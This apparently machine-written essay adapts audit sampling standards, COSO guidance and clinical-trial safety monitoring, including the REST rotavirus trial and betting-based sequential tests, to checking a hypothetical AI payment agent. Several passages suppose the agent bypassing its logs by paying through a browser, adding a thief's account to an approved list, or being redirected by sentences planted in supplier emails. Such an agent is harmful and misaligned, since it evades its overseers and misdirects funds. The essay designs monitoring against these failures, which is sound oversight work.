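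In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of public companies. Its sampling rules are in *AS 2315*, whose original text took effect in 1983.

### Testing a control, step by step

Suppose clerks still make the manufacturer's payments, and a manager has to sign every order above $10,000. An auditor wants to know whether managers signed all such orders last year.

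The auditor first defines a deviation, which here is an order above $10,000 that went to the bank without a manager's signature. The auditor should settle doubtful cases, such as a signature added a day late, before drawing the sample, because afterwards it is easy to excuse whatever turns up. The population is every order above $10,000 in the year. Each order must have a chance of being selected, and the sample should ideally cover the whole year, since a sample that ends in September can't show that a manager stopped signing in October.

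The auditor then sets the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would leave the planned reliance on the control unchanged. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and won't test it in any other way. It suggests 10% or more for one who plans to rely on it less or has other tests of it. The auditor must also set an acceptable risk of relying on a control whose true deviation rate is above the tolerable rate. For auditors who prefer to quantify this risk, the PCAOB mentions 5% to 10%, which corresponds to 95% to 90% confidence.

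If both figures are 5% and no deviations are expected, the formula for a clean record gives a sample of 59 orders. The population size makes almost no difference unless the population is small. Auditors may also set the sample size by judgement, but it should ordinarily be at least comparable to the size of an efficient statistical sample.

If the paperwork for a selected order is missing, the auditor should ordinarily count that order as a deviation. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing records. Anyone who samples an AI agent's actions could likewise count a payment with no log as a violation.

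The PCAOB gives an example with a sample of 60 and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations, the control passes. If there are two or more, the risk of relying on the control may be too high. At a true rate of 5%, the sample would contain no deviations 4.6% of the time, and two or fewer 42% of the time. The example doesn't cover a single deviation. The sample would contain one or none 19% of the time, so passing the control with one deviation would carry a risk well above the usual 5% to 10%.

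The auditor also asks why each deviation happened. A forged signature calls for a much wider inquiry than a forgotten one, even though each counts as one deviation.

When a control fails the test, the auditor relies on it less and checks more of the payments directly. Good controls often fail the test. If managers forget to sign 1% of orders, well within the tolerable rate, a sample of 60 will contain at least one unsigned order about 45% of the time. Rejecting a good control creates extra work for the auditor, whereas relying on a bad one can leave a serious error in the accounts.

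### How six large firms chose their samples

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. The five that gave figures for tests of controls normally planned for zero deviations, though one sometimes allowed for a single deviation. Their tolerable deviation rates ranged from 5% to 10%. Four used 90% to 95% confidence, and the fifth went as low as 60%. Christensen and colleagues calculated that typical samples ranged from 22 items (a 10% tolerable rate at 90% confidence) to 59 (5% at 95%). At 60% confidence and a 10% tolerable rate, nine items would be enough.

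The firms also differed in what they did after finding a deviation. Two said that an auditor could double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appeared. A respondent at another firm said that its auditors typically did not do this, because they would probably find more deviations. Testing a second batch raises the risk of accepting a control that deviates too often. Suppose an auditor tests 59 items and accepts the control if none deviate. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the chance of accepting the control is 4.8%. That chance rises to 5.6% if the auditor also accepts the control when the first batch has one deviation and a second batch of 59 has none. It rises to 9.5% if the auditor allows a second batch after any number of deviations.

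In tests of monetary amounts, auditors normally project the errors in a sample onto the whole population, but some firms let them set an error aside as an anomaly. One firm prohibited this. Another said that it happened less than half the time and that the audit team could do it without outside consultation. An unusual invoice enters a sample by chance, and the population may contain other unusual invoices that nobody drew. An AI developer who traces a violation to an unusual invoice therefore has reason to count it, despite any temptation to set it aside.

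### Why a limit of 5% can be enough

A deviation from a control does not always cause an error in the accounts. An order without a signature may still result in the right payment to the right supplier. If 5% of orders lack a signature and 1% of those are wrong, only 1 order in 2,000 is both unsigned and wrong.

The auditor also tests the accounts directly. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which governs audits of internal control, requires such tests for every relevant part of the financial statements, however well the controls performed. The sampling standard includes a simple model of how the layers of protection combine:

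AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR is the risk that a material misstatement (an error large or serious enough to matter to users of the accounts) remains undetected after the whole audit. IR is the risk that such an error arises, and CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it. AP is the risk that the auditor's broader checks, such as comparing this year's totals with last year's, miss it too. TD is the risk that the test of individual transactions misses it as well. If the auditor accepts an AR of 5% and sets IR at 100%, CR at 50% and AP at 30%, TD can be as high as 0.05/(0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that 30% confidence was enough for a detailed test when the other risks were low and the broader checks were effective.

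Multiplying the risks works only if each figure applies to errors that the earlier layers missed. Suppose the manufacturer uses a second copy of the agent's language model to review the agent's payments. The second copy is more likely than usual to misjudge an invoice that the first misjudged, so using the reviewer's average error rate would understate the combined risk.

Auditors also judge errors by their size. For each account they set a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects a total of $60,000. In another, the tolerable misstatement is $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 is comfortably below that limit, but if the projection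 is close to $50,000, the true total could easily exceed it.

An auditor may examine every payment that could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement, and sample only the rest. Among the surveyed firms, the most common statistical method for testing amounts was monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. A $100,000 payment is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $1,000 payment. The manufacturer could check its agent's largest payments individually and sample the others by value.

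The auditor's opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The PCAOB justifies the remaining uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If these factors do not justify any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine all the data.

### Sixty payments and an AI agent

If a sample of 59 payments contained no violations, the agent could still be committing 500 a day, which is 5% of its 10,000 daily payments. An agent that made 500 payments a day to unlisted accounts would pass this test about one time in 20. With a sample of 22, the agent could be committing 1,000 violations a day, and the confidence level would be only 90%.

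The auditor's reasons for accepting a loose limit apply only partly here. A payment is usually still correct when a manager forgets to sign the order, but when the agent breaks Rule A and nothing stops the order, the money goes to an unlisted account. If the payment software blocks 999 of every 1,000 such orders, 500 attempts a day become one wrong payment every two days. The company could then accept the loose limit on the agent, but it would need good evidence about the software. Materiality is a sensible test for small overpayments, which the company can add up and compare with a budget, but a poor one for a payment to a company under sanctions, which may be illegal whatever the amount.

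The PCAOB cautions that risk levels used for sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many interrelated tests and sources of evidence. For the same reason, audit sample sizes may not suit other fields. A vendor who tests 59 payments and cites audit practice is using an auditor's sample size without the other evidence that makes it acceptable.

### Searching for a single bad payment

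When even one violation would be serious, auditors can use discovery sampling. They decide how many violations would be intolerable and draw enough items to have a high chance, such as 95%, of including at least one if that many exist. If they find one, they stop sampling and investigate.

Suppose k of a day's N payments are violations and the auditor draws n different payments at random. The chance of missing every violation is about (1 − n/N)^k. For the agent's 10,000 daily payments, this gives the following sample sizes.

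| Violations among 10,000 payments | Payments to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

An auditor can usually find a widespread fault with a small sample, but reliably finding a single wrong payment means checking nearly all of them. At that point, it makes sense to check the remaining 500 too.

These figures assume random selection. Auditors may also select items haphazardly, with neither a deliberate pattern nor a random method. Five of the six firms in the survey allowed this for tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when auditors did so. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to choose unbiased samples this way.

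Even a modest bias in choosing the sample matters. Suppose the violation rate is 5%, but the person scrolling through the payments is half as likely to pick a violation as any other payment, perhaps because they tend to pick familiar supplier names. The chance that 59 payments contain no violation rises from 5% to 22%. For firms that require larger samples when the sampling is nonstatistical, a professional guide that Christensen and colleagues cite suggests an increase of 10% to 50%. With 50% more payments, the chance would still be about 10%. A company with an electronic record of its agent's payments can easily draw a random sample, so it has little reason to accept this bias.

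### Actions missing from the log

Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same test to every item. A larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, including the use of a test that could not have revealed the problem.

The PCAOB's example concerns receivables, the money that customers owe a company. Auditors often write to the customers in the ledger and ask them to confirm their balances. No matter how many letters they send, they won't discover a customer's debt that the company never recorded. To find omissions, auditors have to start from a source that includes the missing items. They can find unrecorded sales by checking shipping documents, and unrecorded purchases by checking payments the company made later.

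The same problem arises if the payment agent can act without leaving a log entry. Suppose it normally pays through a tool that records each order, but can also log in to the bank's website with a browser. The tool's log would not show payments made through the browser, so an auditor would have to start from the bank statement and look for each payment in the log. For Rule B, the ban on misleading suppliers, the auditor could start from the mail server's record of sent messages. Either source is useful only if the agent cannot edit it or act without being recorded in it.

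Concealed fraud can defeat a test even when the record is complete. The PCAOB notes that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error. People can get around controls by colluding or using a manager's authority to override them. Random selection prevents a fraudster from knowing which items the auditor will examine, but it doesn't help the auditor recognise a convincing forgery. If the agent has added a thief's account to the approved list, payments to it will always pass the check. To find the theft, the auditor must separately test changes to the list, for example by calling suppliers on telephone numbers that the agent did not provide.

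According to the sampling standard, good planning, supervision and conduct can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. A revised version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the PCAOB (2024) only removed a reference to a standard it was withdrawing and left the sampling rules unchanged. The revision accompanies QC 1000, a new standard for audit firms' quality control. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the last amendments to QC 1000 in early November.

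The claim that nonsampling risk can become negligible is plausible when reviewers are checking for a missing signature, but much less so for Rule B, because a reviewer may read a misleading message and see nothing wrong with it.

### Checking every payment

The manufacturer doesn't need to sample for Rule A, because a program can check every payment on the bank statement. Auditors increasingly have rules for this kind of work. In June 2024, for example, the PCAOB adopted amendments on using software to analyse electronic information (SEC, 2024).

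Checking every payment removes sampling risk, but only for the period checked. For a record claim about January to March, the agent's 900,000 payments are the whole population. For a forecast about April, they are a sample of what the agent might do, and they give the company only an upper bound on the agent's violation rate. Even after a full year of 3.65 million payments without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1 in 1.2 million, assuming that payments are independent and conditions stay the same. If the true rate were that high, the company should expect about three violations in the following year.

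A change of model makes earlier records less relevant. Suppose the vendor replaced the agent's model on 1 March, and an auditor drew 59 payments spread evenly over the quarter. Only about 20 would come from the new model. Even if all 20 were clean, the auditor couldn't rule out a violation rate of 14% for that model.

A clean record also does not show that the company's blocking software works, since the software may have had nothing to block. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to infer that a control is effective because they found no misstatements. They have to test the control itself, for example by submitting an order for an unlisted account to a test copy of the software.

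### Testing an automated control once

For ordinary software, testing each kind of case once may be enough, and the auditor may not have to repeat the test the following year. Under PCAOB rules, auditors can use benchmarking for entirely automated controls, since these generally don't break down through human failure. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline, and in later years can conclude that it still works after verifying that it hasn't changed. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

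Benchmarking suits a control that auditors can match to a defined program, in a stable system that keeps reliable records of when each program was compiled. Auditors eventually have to establish a new baseline, but the rules set no fixed interval. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally appropriate, and notes that auditors typically can't use benchmarking in some high-risk areas, such as revenue.

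The strategy works because ordinary programs handle cases of the same kind with the same instructions. If a program that looks up account numbers in a list rejects one unlisted number, it should reject the others, and it should still do so next year if nobody has changed it.

A language model does not meet these conditions. Even if the company made its output repeatable, a correct response to one invoice wouldn't guarantee a correct response to another that differs by a few words. So the auditor can't divide the invoices into a few classes and test one from each, as they could for the account check.

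It is also harder to establish that a model has not changed. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software whose vendor prevents customers from changing the code. A company that uses a model over the internet can't change it either, but the vendor can. The company could instead run a downloaded model on its own servers and check that the file remains identical. That would show that the model is unchanged, but its responses could still vary.

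An unchanged control can fail if the data it depends on change. A program that calculates interest needs a correct table of rates, and a control designed for positive amounts may stop working when negative ones appear. Auditors therefore have to consider related files and settings as well as the program. The payment agent depends on everything it reads, including its instructions, its database and each supplier's emails. Outsiders write some of this text every day, and a supplier could include a sentence meant to redirect a payment.

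An auditor could therefore benchmark the program that checks account numbers, if the company also controls who can edit the approved list, but could not benchmark the agent.

### COSO's alternative for generative AI

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of five accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. It had issued guidance on software robots that follow fixed rules before turning to generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) starts from the premise that generative AI is probabilistic, changes often and can be confidently wrong, and it advises companies to treat the outputs as claims that need validation.

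The evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. In one example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them using only the AI's output. The company is relying on the AI, so it should record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee instead repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items, COSO calls this non-reliance and allows proportionately less evidence.

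That distinction is too generous when the sample is small. If an employee repeats 59 of 10,000 matches, the results help estimate the error rate, but the company still depends on the AI for the 9,941 matches the employee has not checked.

COSO lists five ways to validate an AI system's work, which a company can combine according to the risk:

- People review the outputs, by repeating all the work or by sampling exceptions.
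- Testers run prepared cases, including unusual ones.
- The company compares the outputs with those of other models or of a conventional algorithm.
- Software monitors the outputs for anomalies and gradual changes.
- An independent party reviews or certifies the system.

A review limited to exceptions has the same weakness as letters to recorded customers. If the exceptions are cases the AI flagged as doubtful, reviewers will never see the errors it made confidently. They also need a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

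Benchmarking lets an auditor carry an old result forward, whereas COSO asks companies to retest AI systems periodically and validate vendor updates before using them. Changes to prompts and thresholds need documented approval. In one example, an AI agent posts a reconciled transaction automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the transaction breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone must check a sample of transactions afterwards.

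The word "validated" matters here because a system may give a high score to a bad match. COSO leaves the company to decide how much testing is enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 automatic postings are wrong, the company would need a random sample of about 3,000 with no errors. It would need a new sample after any update that might change the error rate. Reading 3,000 messages to suppliers at a minute each would take 50 hours per update.

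One of COSO's cases shows why retesting matters. A legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI worked well on clean documents but much less well on scanned faxes, so the team sent doubtful faxes to human reviewers. Quarterly monitoring later revealed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks alone, such a fault could go unnoticed for up to three months, during which the payment agent would make about 900,000 payments.

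COSO also suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may have to change for probabilistic systems. Companies could set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass-or-fail standard. This is reasonable for Rule B, which takes judgement to apply. For Rule A, which a short program can enforce, the company should keep the pass-or-fail standard.

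## Clinical trials: watching for harm as results arrive

Medical researchers examine results while a trial is still running, because a treatment may be killing patients and a quarterly check could come too late. However, each additional look raises the risk that they will mistake random variation for a real effect.

### Why repeated looks cause false findings

Suppose researchers compare two treatments that are equally good. They call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large in no more than 5% of such trials, so a single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false finding. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how this chance grows if the researchers repeat the test at equal intervals and stop as soon as they find a significant difference. It is 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred,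 and it approaches 100% as the number of tests increases.

Five tests on separate sets of patients would give a chance of 23%. The figure for repeated looks is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

Early results also vary widely. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of two treatments with identical success rates. About 40% of the way through, one treatment had succeeded in 45 patients and the other in 29, a statistically significant difference. At the end the gap was still 16 patients, but it was no longer significant in the much larger sample.

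When Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of the research teams had analysed their results before the trial ended. Of the 38 teams that answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

### Stricter limits for each look

Pocock's remedy uses the same stricter significance level at every look. With five looks, a level of 1.58% at each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. Two other well-known rules save most of the permitted error for the end. Richard Peto's rule requires very strong evidence at every look except the last. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate.

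| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Each number is a limit for the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The trial stops if the p-value falls below the limit.

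Pocock applied the five-look rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, giving a p-value of about 0.039. This would have been significant in a single test, but it did not meet Pocock's limit, and Pocock described the result as interesting but inconclusive. It would have narrowly met the O'Brien–Fleming limit. Researchers who choose between the rules after seeing the data can therefore choose whether such a result counts as significant.

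These rules fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction in 1983 by treating the permitted error as a budget. A function α(t) states how much of the budget the researchers may have spent once they have collected a share t of the planned data. One such function, which behaves much like the O'Brien–Fleming rule, is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t),

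where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It allows 0.009% after a quarter of the data, 0.56% after half and the full 5% at the end. At each look, the statistician sets the limit so that the total chance of a false finding up to that point equals α(t). The looks can come at any time, provided that the researchers don't time them according to the results.

Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used this approach. The researchers planned to enroll 690 patients and to check the results after 25%, 50% and 75% of them had completed follow-up. At the first check, the benefit of surgically removing the clot had a p-value of 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling patients. By then 221 had joined, and the analysis of all of them gave almost the same estimate of the benefit as the first check.

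### The committee that sees the results

Somebody has to see the results to apply these limits, but Pocock warns that doctors who see them may change how they take part in the trial. Sponsors therefore often appoint a data monitoring committee, whose role the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The committee is a group of experts, independent of the sponsor, who regularly review the accumulating data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Often nobody else can see the results for each treatment separately.

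In FEAST, a trial of fluid treatment for critically ill African children, statisticians prepared two reports for each committee meeting. *When enough is enough* explains that the open report pooled the treatment groups, while a closed report for the committee alone compared them. The committee's charter contained no explicit stopping rule, but the protocol's standard was proof beyond reasonable doubt that one treatment was better. Ciolino and colleagues advise committees to treat even a numerical limit as a guide and consider it alongside everything else they know.

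In the FDA's view, limits for harm are usually looser than limits for benefit, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. While a committee waits for stronger proof of harm, more participants may be harmed. Waiting for stronger proof of benefit delays a good treatment, but it also protects future patients from a useless one.

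Trials differ in how strong the evidence of harm must be. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* sets the limit for increased deaths in a trial of a ventilation technique at a p-value of 0.01. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)* sets a far stricter one-sided limit of 0.0005 for stopping a defibrillation trial for harm.

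Committees must also weigh harm against benefit. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 participants had joined, because some had serious rises in liver enzymes. Ciolino and colleagues note that patients might accept such a risk from a drug that clearly helped them, but the researchers later confirmed that atabecestat made cognition worse.

### Which harms a trial is large enough to reveal

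A committee can't find a harm that is too rare to occur in the trial. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), the European text of the international guideline ICH E1, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It recommends that about 1,500 people in total take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

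| Patients who suffer the harm | Cases expected among 1,500 | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

Under the guideline, researchers should be able to characterise events that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but not events rarer than 1 in 1,000. A single case often isn't enough to raise suspicion, because the same illness may occur without the drug. The guideline applies the rule of three to the 100 patients treated for a year. If none has a serious reaction, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%.

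The guideline calls for more patients in some situations, such as when a similar drug has caused a specific serious harm. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the FDA acknowledges that no set of trials before approval can be large enough to reveal every safety problem. It will accept less certainty about the risks of a drug that offers a unique and important benefit.

By these standards, the evidence before approval would be thin for a payment agent, which makes 1,500 payments in less than four hours. A violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one violation a day.

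### REST: a trial designed around a rare harm

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The first US vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. Its trials had found a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it, but too few to show a significant risk. Within a year, doctors and others had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants to a national reporting system (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016, *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*). Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

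Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and needed to show that it did not carry the same risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the resulting Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST). In this four-year study, which began in 2001, about 70,000 infants in 11 countries received three oral doses of either the vaccine or a placebo. The researchers gave the first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception is naturally uncommon, so that any extra cases would stand out.

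The vaccine had to meet two conditions. During the trial, intussusception cases in the vaccine group could not reach either of two stopping boundaries for harm. At the end, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be 10 or lower. The relative risk is the rate of intussusception in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group.

One stopping boundary covered the 42 days after each dose. If the vaccine were harmless, each case would be equally likely to come from either group. More generally, for a relative risk R, the chance that a given case comes from the vaccine group is R/(1 + R). The boundary was the point where the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for R rose above 1. Six cases would reach it if they were the first six and all in the vaccine group, because a harmless vaccine would produce that result only 1.6% of the time, below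 the 2.5% allowed on that side of the interval. Five out of five would not be enough, because a harmless vaccine would produce that result 3.1% of the time.

The other boundary focused on the first week after each dose, when RotaShield had caused most of its cases. It compared cases in the vaccine group during that week with cases in the placebo group over the full 42 days. If the vaccine were harmless, only about 17% of the cases counted would be in the vaccine group, so three cases there and none in the placebo group would be enough to reach the boundary.

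Heyse and colleagues did not correct for repeated looks at the data, because a correction would have made it harder to stop the trial for harm. After each confirmed case, an independent committee learned which group the case belonged to and decided whether to recommend stopping.

The designers simulated 10,000 sequences of cases at each level of risk to see how the design would perform. A vaccine with no added risk had a 0.94 chance of passing and a 0.06 chance of triggering a stop. The false-alarm rate stayed low despite the repeated looks, partly because the designers expected only about eight cases, and there are few ways for so small a count to reach a boundary. A vaccine that raised the risk sixfold or more would almost certainly have ended the trial early. With a pattern of risk like RotaShield's, the chance of reaching a boundary was 0.85 or 0.91, depending on which earlier study supplied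 the pattern.

A vaccine like RotaShield would pass at most 15% or 9% of the time, depending on the pattern, compared with 94% for a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 6 or 10. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, a pass raises the probability that the vaccine is harmless to at least about 86% or 91%. REST was a severe test for a risk like RotaShield's, even though so few cases were expected.

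The limit of 10 would have been weak evidence on its own. The planners assumed that about 1.4 in 10,000 infants would develop intussusception without the vaccine during the periods studied. Ten times that rate would mean nearly 13 extra cases per 10,000, far more than RotaShield caused. The stopping boundaries, especially the one for the first week, gave the trial most of its power to detect a risk like RotaShield's.

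### Finding every case

So few cases were expected that missing two or three could have changed the conclusion. Staff therefore telephoned or visited families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, then contacted them every six weeks for the rest of the year. Merck chose trial sites for their ability to keep track of infants, and parents carried cards to show to any doctor who treated their child. A separate committee, which did not know who had received the vaccine, decided whether each suspected case was real.

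Staff completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Follow-up had to be this complete because the missing 0.1% could still have been as many as 70 infants, several times the number of cases. If families had been more likely to drop out when their child fell ill, even a small loss could have hidden the harm.

The designers planned for at least 60,000 infants and could add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, if the result was not yet clear. They needed one extra group. A conventional trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants.

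*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that six of the 34,035 infants in the vaccine group and five of the 34,003 in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. The relative risk was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). Over the full year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group. The vaccine passed the safety test and also cut hospital and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%.

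### What surveillance after licensing found

Regulators still asked for studies after RotaTeq went on sale. A US study of 309,844 first doses found no significant increase in intussusception, but could not rule out an added risk of up to 1.5 cases per 100,000 infants. Studies in other countries had begun to find small risks from RotaTeq or a competing vaccine, Rotarix. The FDA therefore commissioned a larger study, which Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013) describe in *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*.

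Researchers searched insurance records for infants who had developed intussusception after vaccination and confirmed the cases from medical notes. Their main analysis compared how often intussusception occurred in the first 21 days after a dose with how often it occurred in days 22 to 42, adjusting for age. Each infant served as its own control, so lasting differences between infants, such as sex or chronic illness, could not distort the comparison.

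The journal version, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), covers 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq. It reports about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.2. At that rate, roughly a seventh of RotaShield's, REST's vaccine group would have had about half an extra case, too few for the trial to detect however carefully it was run.

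Estimates differ between countries. Yen and colleagues list 7 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 for RotaTeq in Australia, while *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination* reports no apparent increase among Japanese infants. Pooling the randomised trials doesn't reveal the risk either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* counts 37 cases within a year in the vaccine groups and 37 in the control groups.

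Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because the benefits were much larger than the harm. Yen and colleagues estimate that, for one year's births in the United States, the vaccines prevented 53,444 hospital admissions and caused between 35 and 166. RotaTeq is safe in the sense that it does far more good than harm, but it does sometimes cause intussusception.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

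REST's committee reviewed the data after every case. A company could check its payment agent's record after every payment, which is far more checks than a table of five limits can cover. Anytime-valid methods keep their error rate no matter how often people check or when they stop. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) explain these methods in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* as a series of bets against the claim being tested.

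Suppose the company wants to refute the claim that the agent's violation rate is at least p₀. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − p₀). It multiplies its money by 1 + λp₀ after each clean action and by 1 − λ(1 − p₀) after each violation. It rejects the claim if the money ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is

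(1 − p)(1 + λp₀) + p(1 − λ(1 − p₀)) = 1 + λ(p₀ − p).

When p is p₀ or higher, this is at most 1, so the company can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An unsafe agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, even if the company checks after every action and stops at the most favourable moment.

At the largest stake, λ = 1/(1 − p₀), each clean action multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p₀). For p₀ = 5%, the money passes 20 after 59 clean actions, the same number as in a fixed test. But a single violation permanently reduces the money to zero. An agent with a true violation rate of 1%, well below the limit, would have a 45% chance of failing this way within those 59 actions.

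A smaller stake leaves some money after a violation, but the money grows more slowly. The table shows how many actions without a violation the company needs before it can reject a violation rate of 5% or more.

| Stake, as a share of the largest | Clean actions needed with no violation | With one violation | With two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | impossible | impossible |
| 80% | 73 | 112 | 151 |
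| 50% | 116 | 143 | 169 |
| 20% | 287 | 308 | 329 |

A fixed test that allows one violation needs 93 actions in total, compared with 113 at the 80% stake. In exchange for the extra 20 actions, the company may stop at any time. It may also change the stake as it goes, provided it sets each stake before seeing the next result.

The money is also a likelihood ratio. At the 80% stake, it equals the probability of the record if the violation rate is 1%, divided by its probability if the rate is 5%. This partly answers Mayo's objection that likelihood ratios ignore stopping rules. A vendor who names the rival rate in advance and must reach a ratio of 20 can't gain much by choosing when to stop, because an agent with a 5% violation rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that ratio.

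The company can also run the process for every possible rate at once, which gives an upper confidence bound that stays valid throughout. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* calls the resulting series of intervals a confidence sequence. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) reports that research on such methods has grown rapidly.

The method does not require independent actions, but it refutes only the claim that, at every step, the chance of a violation given everything so far is at least p₀. If violations come in yearly bursts, the company may correctly reject that claim during the quiet months without learning anything about the next burst. If the vendor replaces the model, the company should return to one unit of money, or the old model's clean record will count in the new one's favour.

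### An alarm for the payment agent

The company can reverse the bet to create an alarm. To test the claim that the violation rate is at most 1 in 100,000, it could choose a stake of 20. Each violation then multiplies the money by about 21, and each clean payment multiplies it by 0.9998. After a day of 10,000 clean payments, the money is down to 0.14. A first violation raises it to 2.8, and a second raises it to about 60, past the limit of 20.

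A long clean record makes this alarm slow to react. After 30 clean days, the money is so low that it would take 21 violations in quick succession to raise it to 20. Restarting the process every morning would keep the alarm sensitive, but each day would carry its own false-alarm risk of up to 5%. As in drug trials, the company might accept a higher risk of a false alarm when deciding whether to pause the agent than of false reassurance when deciding whether to raise its payment limit.

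*Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes an older method for trials without a control group, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each patient, the researchers calculate the ratio of the results' probability under an unacceptable rate of harm to their probability under an acceptable one. They stop if the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. The company could use this test too, but would first have to choose an acceptable and an unacceptable violation rate.

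### What changes when the subject is an AI agent

REST needed a placebo group because infants develop intussusception without any vaccine. The company needs no comparison group for Rule A, the ban on paying unlisted accounts, because every payment to an unlisted account is a violation. Similarly, the FDA holds that a single case of some rare reactions can implicate a drug, but that common events, such as heart attacks in older patients, require a comparison between groups.

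If the company relies on complaints to detect breaches of Rule B, the ban on misleading suppliers, those complaints are closer to the heart attacks, because suppliers also complain about human clerks. The company could randomly assign suppliers to the agent or to clerks and compare the two groups. The people judging the messages should not know whether the agent or a clerk wrote them, just as REST's reviewers did not know which infants had received the vaccine.

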